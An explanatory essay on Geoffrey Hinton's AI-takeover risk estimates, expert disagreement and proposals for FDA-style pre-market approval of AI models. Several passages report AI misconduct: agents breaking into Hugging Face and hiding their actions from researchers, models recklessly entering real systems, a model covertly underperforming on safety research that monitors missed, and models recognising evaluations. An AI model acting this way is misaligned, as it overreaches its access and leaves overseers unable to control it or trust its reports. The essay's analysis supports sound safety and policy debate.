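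People can also supervise work they could never have done themselves if checking it is easier than doing it. Someone who could never find a proof can still run a program that checks every line of it. If all of a superintelligence's work were this easy to check, people could use the system fairly safely. But no program can check whether a plan to reorganise the power grid would leave the AI that wrote it in control of the grid.

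This part of Hinton's argument has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has observed an intellect far beyond the human level, so the argument relies almost entirely on analogies, which support different conclusions. One of the better reasons to worry comes from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment researcher who backed Coxon in September. He said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

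### No second try

Hinton told the Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". This is nearly true by definition, because a takeover that people could reverse would not be a takeover. It is a good reason to take even a small probability of takeover seriously, but it is not evidence that the probability is higher.

It is uncertain whether smaller failures will come first and teach people enough. Kennedy (2026) interviewed Hinton in November for *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, and the comparison in her headline is oddly hopeful. The Chernobyl accident was terrible, but engineers changed their reactors afterwards. Air travel became safe in much the same way, through successive crash investigations. An AI disaster of that size might persuade governments to act while they still could.

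Lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well until nobody could stop it, so every repair to earlier models would seem to have worked.

Someone can accept that each part of Hinton's argument is possible and still think a takeover very unlikely, because several things would all have to happen. As an illustration, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people build superintelligence within 30 years, a 50 per cent chance that it then tries to take control, and a 50 per cent chance that people fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 20 per cent chance of a takeover. Someone who agrees about the 80 per cent but puts the other two at 20 and 10 per cent gets 1.6 per cent. Two people can therefore agree about the pace of AI and still differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the danger.

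### Where the 10–20 per cent comes from

Hinton does not calculate his estimate. He told Thompson that such numbers "are all just gut feelings", and in April 2025 he called his figure of 10–20 per cent a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He was confident only that the chance of a takeover was very likely between 1 and 99 per cent, a range he said nearly all the experts could agree on.

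Hinton's estimate of 10–20 per cent is partly a compromise with his colleagues. In 2024 he said that his own view, before he allowed for the opinions of less worried people, was above 50 per cent. That probably explains why the newsletter Impact AI gives his range as 10 to 50 per cent. Lowering an estimate because well-informed people disagree is sensible, but it means that the 10–20 per cent is not independent of other experts' guesses and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence alongside them.

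The event Hinton is estimating also changes. In April 2025 he gave 10–20 per cent as the chance of AI taking over, but Lichtenberg and several other journalists give the same figure for human extinction. People could lose control and still survive, so extinction cannot be more likely than takeover and should be somewhat less likely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that this is a general problem with such estimates, because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

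Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk usually covers 30 years. If the risk *r* is the same every year, the chance of getting through all 30 years is (1 − *r*)³⁰. A 10 per cent total risk then works out to about 0.35 per cent a year, and a 20 per cent total risk to about 0.74 per cent. These annual risks are roughly 30 to 60 times an American's chance of dying in a road accident in a given year, which is about 0.012 per cent.

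Hinton has since shortened the period. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that 10 per cent did not seem an unreasonable estimate, though nobody knew how to make a good one. The presenter had asked about a warning from Anthropic researchers that covered the next ten years. Hinton added that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less.

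| Date | Hinton's estimate | Yearly risk, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20% within 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| July 2025 | About 20% within 20 years | 1.1% |
| September 2026 | About 10% within ten years | 1.05% |

The yearly risk at the lower end of Hinton's estimate tripled between 2024 and 2026, though a newspaper reader could easily have thought that he had become no more worried, or had even calmed down.

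The risk would be very low while AI systems are too weak to take over and might rise steeply once they are strong enough. The yearly figures are therefore useful for comparing estimates over different periods, but not for predicting the risk in a particular year, such as 2027.

One recent quotation does not fit the rest. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), an interview El País ran on 21 October 2026, has a headline in which Hinton says "I'm not a doomer" and puts the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1 per cent. Six weeks before the interview ran, he had told *Newsnight* it would be silly to say the chance was only 1 per cent. A month after it ran, he told Kennedy there was "a significant chance" that AI could exterminate mankind. He may have had a narrower event or a shorter period in mind in October. If he did lower his estimate at least tenfold, he seems to have raised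 it again within weeks, which would illustrate how imprecise it is.

### What other experts think

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what Hinton fears.

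The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in a 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
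|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI, no time limit | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The researchers' answers cannot all be right. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Grace and colleagues put the questions to different groups, and people evidently gave higher numbers when the question mentioned control. Since a change of wording can double the answer, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent does not mean much.

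Hinton is considerably more worried than the typical researcher was in 2023. His estimate covers 30 years, while the researchers' estimates covered 100. At a constant rate, the typical researcher's 5 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a year. Hinton's range is 0.35–0.74 per cent a year, or 7 to 14 times as high. The researchers' mean answer was 14.4 per cent, in the middle of Hinton's 30-year range, but a minority with very high estimates pulled it up.

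Expert opinion may have changed since, because both surveys predate the agents of 2026. A smaller survey from 2025 helps explain why experts disagree. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same subgoals. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning about them may make experts worry more, or experts who already worry may be more likely to read about them.

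Prominent individuals differ even more. According to Axios, AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at about 20 and Dario Amodei at between 10 and 25. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune in August that the chance was "not zero" and that anything more precise would be guessing. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) contains answers from five experts, who also disagreed.

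Some respected experts think a takeover is very unlikely, though far fewer think the chance is zero. If Trump meant only that a takeover is very unlikely, Hinton cannot treat that view as proof of ignorance.

### Huang's criticism

On Ezra Klein's podcast on 23 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that Hinton's estimate was not grounded in science or research, and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang is right about this, and Hinton had already conceded it in August, when he told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

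Hinton answered in the Guardian interview that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison is good in one respect, because a passenger does not need an exact figure. A 5 per cent chance would be just as good a reason to stay off the bus.

The bus analogy is weaker in other respects. It assumes that the estimated chance of disaster is about right, which Huang disputes. If the real chance of a crash were one in a million, the passenger should get on. A passenger also loses very little by staying off a bus, whereas giving up advanced AI might mean giving up medical treatments, and Hinton himself expects AI to bring large benefits in health care. And a passenger can decide alone not to travel, but no single person or country can stop humanity from developing advanced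 AI.

Huang has also made a prediction, telling CBS there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). If the risk is constant over time, Hinton's 30-year estimate implies a risk of 1.4 to 2.9 per cent over the four years to the end of 2030, so the two men differ little about this decade. But Huang has no more data for his zero than Hinton has for his 10 per cent, and zero is harder to defend because it leaves no room for error.

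His complaint that alarm does harm deserves more attention than it usually gets. He said alarm could scare young people away from college by making them think AI will take their jobs, and that it is hurting the industry. Hinton's past statements offer some support. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and hospitals would be short of doctors if medical schools had listened. According to Thompson, Hinton also once suggested that Thompson's son become a plumber instead of going into the media. But by July 2025 Hinton was recommending that the boy get a broad liberal education with some mathematics and science, which does not discourage college. The harm done by a warning also has to be weighed against the harm it might prevent, and that depends on how large the danger is.

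Huang also suggested that AI leaders who warn of catastrophe must have "ulterior reasons". He is not a neutral judge of their motives, because Nvidia supplies the chips for much of the industry and would lose sales in a slowdown.

Huang agrees with Hinton more than the insults suggest. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he saw two engineering problems in the break-in at Hugging Face: testers had failed to contain the agents, and nobody had successfully told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits. If the companies cannot contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He thought most of them spend about 80 per cent of their effort on making models more capable, and he expected most of their effort to go into checking models in future. He and Hinton disagree about whether engineers will solve these problems before the systems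 become too capable to contain. Hinton doubts it, while Huang, who has spent decades designing chips that have to work first time, assumes that they will.

### LeCun's technical objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs the start-up AMI Labs, doubts that today's kind of AI can become powerful enough to be dangerous. He argues that language models learn mostly from text, have no proper model of how the world works and cannot plan, a view Thompson relayed to Hinton after interviewing LeCun the day before. According to Axios, LeCun considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

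He has also made the argument mathematically. A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time. If each word carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being sound, and a 5,000-word answer less than 1 per cent, so long plans would almost always fail. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model can never correct a mistake. Today's agents often do, and by late 2026 they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

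Hinton told Thompson that AI was getting better in every area on LeCun's list. Thompson then raised a study by Apple researchers, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which models failed as logic puzzles became harder. Hinton replied that people also give up when a problem gets too hard, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason at all. Progress over the following year supported Hinton's view. Systems built around language models still have odd gaps, especially in interpreting pictures, but they have become much better at planning than their limits in 2025 suggested.

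LeCun's other objection, which has held up better, is that a harmful AI is unlikely because someone would have to design the bad intention into it. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that people want to dominate because evolution made them that way, and that intelligence alone brings no such desire. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to want power for its own sake, but Hinton's claim is that an agent might seek power only because it helps with a task. Reasoning alone can't settle whether agents will do this on a large scale, because that is a question about how they behave.

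### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Huang said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and gave the one about radiologists as his example. Hinton says that he was talking only about interpreting medical images, and that he expected AI to do most of this within about five years, with radiologists checking its work. He told Thompson he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he underestimated how conservative the medical profession is. That would move the date to about 2031, though he added that he would be foolish to insist on exactly three after being so wrong once.

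This defence is a little generous to Hinton. His advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer of them, and they still need plenty. He judged the technology better than how quickly hospitals would adopt it. His forecast of a takeover could suffer from the same mistake if companies and governments hand over control more slowly than he expects. But that possibility is only limited reassurance, because many companies have given AI agents access to their computers much faster than hospitals adopted image readers.

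Hinton's other forecasts have been more accurate. He was right about neural networks, his biggest bet. In his New York talk in May 2026, he predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Lichtenberg reports that an AI had that morning proved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's theorems with a branch of mathematics nobody had thought to apply. By the end of the year, models had proved others that people had failed to prove for decades, so if anything his prediction was too cautious. He also told the Guardian that people had once dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to one another as science fiction, "and it's all happened", which is fair with respect to the agents.

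In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that the best models would score 32 per cent on one difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

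So Hinton's famous mistake was to expect progress too soon, though the more common mistake now is to expect it too late. Todd's results also make the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent less reassuring, since people who underestimate how capable AI will be are likely to underestimate the harm it could do. But Todd scored forecasts of ability and revenue. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will turn on people, and nobody has a track record of predicting the latter.

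### The evidence from 2026

Hinton can now cite real incidents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together during the break-in at Hugging Face, and Ma writes that they also conspired to hide their actions from human researchers. In September, OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. The agents' cooperation makes it more plausible that many copies could act as one, although they cooperated by exchanging messages rather than by averaging gradients.

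Anthropic described four similar cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a set-up error connected them to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This supports Hinton's claim that AI systems put the task ahead of other things people care about. It is not evidence of a drive for power or survival, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The set-up error, which people made, also matters for the question of control.

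OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is more troubling in some ways. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented matching work as capabilities research. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance.

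The finding bears most directly on whether people can control a capable system, because supervisors who cannot tell deliberately poor work from honest failure have already lost some control. It fits Hinton's account of motives less well. The drop in performance was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought that an open refusal would often have been right. Quietly underperforming on objectionable tasks is very different from trying to gain power. But the model was still acting on something other than its instructions, which nobody had intended, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

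None of these systems came close to taking over. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. In October the testing group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

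METR's judgement supports Huang in the short run, because it gives a reason to think that the models of mid-2026 could not have carried out a takeover even if they had been inclined to. In the longer run it supports Hinton. If models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless the methods of controlling them improve at least as quickly. The incidents of 2026 do not show that those methods are keeping up, but they also do not justify putting the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent or any other figure. At most, they show that a takeover is a serious possibility whose likelihood nobody can yet measure.

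## What rules does Hinton want, and what is said against them?

Governments regulate many dangers whose probability nobody can measure, so uncertainty about an AI takeover is not a reason to do nothing about it. In talks and interviews during 2026, Hinton described the policy he wants, though he has not drafted a law. He said companies should have to prove that a model is safe before they release it. He also said researchers should find out how to make AI care about people, and countries should share what they learn.

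### Approval before release

In July 2026 Hinton told state lawmakers in Chicago that rules should steer developers towards making AI "intrinsically good". On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* on 6 October, he told the host, Nayeema Raza, that regulation should be less like a car's brakes and more like its steering wheel, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu. He does not expect AI development to stop, because AI is too useful and profitable, and some companies and countries would carry on anyway. He wants governments to use rules, taxes and incentives so that companies make money from products that do people good.

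Hinton's main proposal in the interview is pre-market approval, under which a company may sell a product only after a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that he compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale in the United States. Hinton said that convincing the FDA costs a drug company about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least this kind of requirement. That figure is reasonable for the whole cost of developing a drug, including the cost of drugs that fail. The safety evidence for an AI model might cost far less.

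According to Huxiu, Hinton heard the idea at the Senate briefing in September and liked it because it moves the burden of proof. At present, a company releases a model and the public finds out what is wrong with it. The briefing left him slightly more hopeful about politicians, though he pointed out that senators who come to such a meeting are already more interested than most.

Hinton guessed that only a year or two remained to prepare before things got much worse. He was not predicting that AI would kill everyone by 2028. His reason is that companies increasingly use AI to improve AI, which could speed up progress. On 28 September he had co-signed a paper on this possibility, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, with Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. The paper acknowledges that the evidence is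 preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data could slow the process.

Hinton rejects self-regulation, the approach Trump took in the September accord. In November he told Margaret Hoover, the host of PBS's *Firing Line*, that letting AI companies regulate themselves was absurd, according to a Chinese translation by Guancha, a Shanghai news site. He gave Dario Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown an A, and an A+ for the courage to propose it. But he told Raza that large AI companies usually support "reasonable" regulation until somebody proposes a specific rule.

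People can agree with Hinton about this without sharing his fears. Gary Marcus, who thinks it is a mistake to call AI systems "beings", made the same complaint on the day of the accord in PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

### Maternal instincts

Approval would achieve little if nobody knew how to build a model that deserved it. Hinton suggests giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her baby. Rogelberg (2025) covered the idea in August, and in December Hinton told Zhao that he had held it for only a few months.

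Hinton reasons that people will not stay in charge of machines much smarter than themselves, so they should build machines that want humans to flourish. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but she looks after it because she cares about it, partly because of hormones and partly because she can't bear the sound of its crying. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said. He thinks such an AI would keep its instincts even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off. If one AI mother went rogue, other AI mothers would have to restrain it, because people could not.

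This last point is hard to reconcile with his October interview. When Raza asked why AI should not regulate AI, Hinton answered that it could help with testing and monitoring but that people must keep the final say. People in the position of babies would not have that authority. Perhaps he means that people should keep authority for as long as they can and hope AI treats them kindly afterwards. That would be consistent, but he has not said so explicitly.

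Hinton offers this in place of an emergency off switch, which some members of Congress want to make compulsory. He told Hoover that a person would have to hold the switch, and a superintelligence would talk that person out of using it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was already more persuasive than champion debaters. But a company could keep whoever holds the switch from ever talking to the model, or require several people to agree before anyone ignored an alarm. An off switch may also work on today's agents, so Hinton's objection is not a good reason to leave the switch out of a law.

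Nobody yet knows how to carry out the maternal proposal. A programmer cannot add a line telling a model to love people, because the model learns its behaviour from examples and rewards. Rewarding it for caring answers may produce real concern for people or only skill at sounding concerned, since both would earn the same reward. Hinton compares today's models to a child who grows up among liars and is then told to be honest. He suggests showing a model mostly good behaviour early in training and introducing bad behaviour later.

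There is some evidence that this sort of approach helps. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older models on stories of AIs behaving well, among other things, and the models then behaved better in quite different situations. But Jack Lindsey, who studies how models work internally at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". We can't infer much from either about a system cleverer than its trainers.

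Hinton told Hoover that he thought a caring AI was possible but that hardly anyone was researching it. A government could fund that research now, but it could not sensibly require maternal instincts by law, because inspectors would have no way to test for them. It is also debatable whether people should want a motherly AI. Good mothers often overrule their babies, and an AI that put people's safety above all else might not let them make many decisions for themselves.

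### How a regulator would review a model

In September OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, the sort of decision that Hinton wants a regulator to make. Saachi Jain, who is in charge of safety at OpenAI, said the model had become better at sustained, difficult work but still had weaknesses in keeping to its permissions and reporting its actions, according to IT之家. OpenAI was free to release it anyway. Under pre-market approval, the company would have had to send its test results to a regulator, which could have blocked the release.

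**What triggers a review.** A law would first have to say which models need approval. The easiest thing to measure is the amount of computing used in training, and California's law sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A small model may also gain dangerous skills with very little training of its own through distillation, in which it learns to copy a large model's full range of predictions. Hinton helped invent this method and explained it to Raza.

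A better trigger would therefore be what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended computer or working for days without supervision. Nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, so every sizeable developer would have to run a short standard test. Only models that scored above a set level would get a full review.

The company would have to submit evidence on the model's dangerous abilities, how it behaves when breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and what would limit the damage if it did break one. Regulators should also run their own tests, because a company can choose tests that its model will pass.

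Even thousands of successful tests can't rule out rare failures. If a model completes 10,000 varied tasks without a serious failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But at a rate just under that limit, a model given 100 million similar tasks a day would have nearly 30,000 serious failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a regulator would need about three million tests that resemble real use, with no failures.

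The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs voluntary tests of AI models, which Congress could make compulsory much sooner than it could set up a new agency. The centre would need the legal power to refuse a model. It would also need many more specialists, whom AI companies can pay several times a government salary.

Companies change their AI models constantly, and a new review for every change would be unworkable. The FDA already deals with this problem in medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The same approach could cover small corrections to a chatbot, but giving the chatbot control of a customer's bank account would need a new review even if the model stayed the same.

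### Where the comparison with medicines fails

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model may know that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not mean that the model was behaving well only for the testers, but it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than good trial results are for a drug.

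Drug regulators also know roughly what they are looking for. A blood-pressure pill should lower blood pressure, and doctors can watch a few thousand patients for side effects. A general AI model has no single purpose, and its side effects may affect people who never used it. A trial could not test for the outcome Hinton fears most, an AI takeover, because if one happened, no one would be left to act on the results. A regulator could only look for warning signs, such as a model that disables its monitoring, and judge the risk from those.

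The most serious problem is that a rule about sales can take effect too late. As Hinton told Raza, a model stored as a file does nothing, and the danger begins when the company runs it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and Anthropic's models entered real systems in the same way, before a rule about sales would have applied. Hinton did not mention that medicine addresses this problem by requiring a company to get the FDA's permission before it first tries a new drug on people. The equivalent for AI would be an inspection of the computers meant to contain a model before the company runs its first risky test. If the danger is an escape, that inspection might matter more than approval for sale.

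Finally, a regulator can recall a dangerous drug but not a model that anyone has been free to download, so any mistake in approving such a model would be permanent.

### What three states already require

No American state requires approval, but California, New York and Illinois have laws that go further than self-regulation. These laws place their heaviest duties on large frontier developers. In California and New York, those duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which excludes most start-ups.

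California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report such dangers. Each company writes its own framework, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework.

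New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, and it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have taken a step towards Hinton's position by prohibiting companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the legislature removed that clause in negotiations.

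Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

| | September accord | State laws | Pre-market approval |
|---|---|---|---|
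| Who decides what is safe enough | The company | The company, which must publish its framework | A regulator |
| Who checks | The company and an auditor it hires | State officials, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | A regulator, before release |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | None in the accord | Fines | Fines, and no permission to sell |
| Can the government stop a release in advance? | No | No | Yes |

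The fines are tiny for the most important companies. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion by July, or $1 million about every five minutes. The laws are more useful for the information they make companies disclose. A company that has published a framework can no longer change its standards quietly, and an employee who sees it break them has somewhere to report it.

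### The case against approval

The oldest objection to pre-market approval is that delay does harm too. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from the drugs they didn't get than they gained from avoiding ineffective ones. A regulator who fears blame will tend to be too slow, because people harmed by a bad drug are easier to identify than people who died waiting for a good one. An approval process for AI would similarly delay systems that could save lives by designing treatments or finding hospitals' security flaws before criminals do.

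Defenders of the FDA have an equally good example from the same period. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer there, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because the manufacturer's evidence was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. The amount of delay worth accepting depends on how bad the worst mistakes could be, and Hinton thinks the worst mistakes with AI are far worse than thalidomide. OpenAI's experience also suggests that caution can cause little delay. The company dropped a release planned for October and brought out a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

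Approval could also help the companies it is supposed to restrain. If it really cost a billion dollars, OpenAI could afford it but a university laboratory could not. Huang Jingyang, an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, describes Amodei's call for a slowdown as partly a contest over who gets to define AI safety. David Sacks has made a similar charge more bluntly for years. Exempting small developers, as the states do, answers much of the objection, but a small company could still distil a dangerous model from a large one. Testing what each model can do would close most of that gap if the tests were cheap.

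The weakness of present tests is a problem for both regulators and companies. If nobody can show that a model is safe, a strict regulator would approve nothing, and a lenient one would officially approve models that nobody understands, which customers might then trust more than they should. But companies rely on the same tests when they decide for themselves. A regulator could at least compare results between companies, and could approve a model for limited use while the science improved. The weakness of the tests is a good reason to start with access and compulsory testing, and to let officials refuse approval only in clear cases.

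Companies also complain that rules differ from state to state. After a serious incident, a developer might have to report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, using different forms and perhaps different definitions. The different deadlines are a minor nuisance, since a company that meets the shortest one meets them all. Fifty approval systems would be much worse, because one state could delay a product for the whole country or lack the experts to judge it. That is a strong argument for a single federal system, but it does not justify getting rid of state laws before one exists.

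Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist, objects to the emphasis on extinction. She agrees that AI carries urgent risks, but she told Hoover in 2025 that policy built around exaggerated claims was not constructive. When Hoover put this to Hinton, he replied that the public should compare experts who had given up jobs to warn about AI with company owners who say there is nothing to worry about. That hardly answers Li, since she also sees urgent risks. She argues that politicians have limited attention, and Hinton partly accepts this. He said that they were busy with bias, jobs and taxes, which he called important, and had not grasped the threat to human survival.

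### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

Trump's main argument against rules is that the United States must not lose its lead over China. The argument holds only if the lead is small enough to lose, rules would slow American companies by more than that lead, and China would not accept similar limits.

The lead is only a matter of months, and AI improves fast enough for months to matter. METR estimated in November that the length of software task a model can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best rival models might progress to tasks nearly 1.8 times as long during a three-month review.

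But a review delays the release of a model, and the company can work on the next one in the meantime. If every new model waited three months, the American lead in public products would shrink by three months once and then stay constant, unless lost sales also left the companies with less money for research. A year-long review could put products on the American market behind Chinese models that anyone can download. The China argument is therefore decisive against a process as slow as the one for medicines, but fairly weak against a quick one. The same reasoning should worry Hinton, however, because it means that requiring approval for sale would do little to slow what companies build in private.

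Washington can also protect its lead while regulating American companies. Since 19 November it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the centres are abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such computing power. A delay that long would more than offset a three-month review in America.

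China also regulates AI more strictly than Trump's argument implies. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under an official technical standard, they should test the model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and check that it refuses at least 95 per cent of those it should refuse. This is a form of pre-market approval, and Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders while subject to it.

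Hinton has a different kind of approval in mind, though. The first danger on the Chinese standard's list is content that violates "core socialist values", and a model could pass even if it were very good at escaping from a test computer. A national safety framework that China revised in 2025 does discuss loss of control, but it is voluntary. The Chinese system shows that a country can require approval and remain competitive, but it does not show that China is preventing an AI takeover.

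Guancha's headline quotes the claim that China understands AI much more deeply than the American government does, a comparison that would please its readers. The claim may be true, since many Chinese leaders are trained engineers, but a government can understand a danger and still refuse to give up an advantage.

Hinton answers the China argument by saying that no government wants AI to take over. In an interview clip that China's state broadcaster CCTV used in October, he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War, although they were opponents on nearly everything else. Constantin reports that Hinton and about 400 other scientists called for an international containment body in October. That body would depend on the same kind of shared interest.

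The Cold War is a less reassuring precedent than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after nearly going to war over Cuba, and went on building warheads for another two decades. They could also count each other's missile silos from space. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what is being trained inside, so neither the United States nor China could easily check that the other was keeping a promise to slow down. Each may also think that its own engineers will keep control and that the real danger is the other country developing advanced AI first. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) found this attitude, with each government seeing the other as the problem.

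Huang Jingyang expects only voluntary arrangements for this reason, such as warnings about misuse, reports of unusual incidents and exchanges between scientists. The two governments have started on some of this. They agreed on the incident channel in September and planned another round of AI talks for November. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already working. The European Union went further by ratifying the Council of Europe's AI treaty in May, according to Stan, but that treaty deals mainly with human rights and democracy and would not stop an escape.

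Hinton's narrower proposal, that countries share methods for making AI good, is much more practical than a joint slowdown. If American researchers discovered how to make a model care about people, they would gain by telling China, and nobody would need to check that China used the method, because it would have its own reasons to. Governments would hesitate mainly to share discoveries that also make models more capable. Some safety techniques do this, including the training that turned unpredictable text generators into assistants that follow instructions.

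### Public opinion and the new Congress

Most American adults think that AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published under that title in October 2026. Yet 21 per cent of those polled said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot question in the coming elections. People who find AI both useful and worrying are a natural audience for Hinton's claim that it needs a steering wheel. In the interview that Rogelberg covered in 2025, he had already said, "We have to have the public put pressure on governments."

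A poll about speed does not show support for any particular rule. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about a job, an electricity bill or a child's chatbot, and approval of the kind Hinton wants would not help with jobs or electricity bills. Support might also fall if people learned that approval could mean waiting months for a product that other countries already had.

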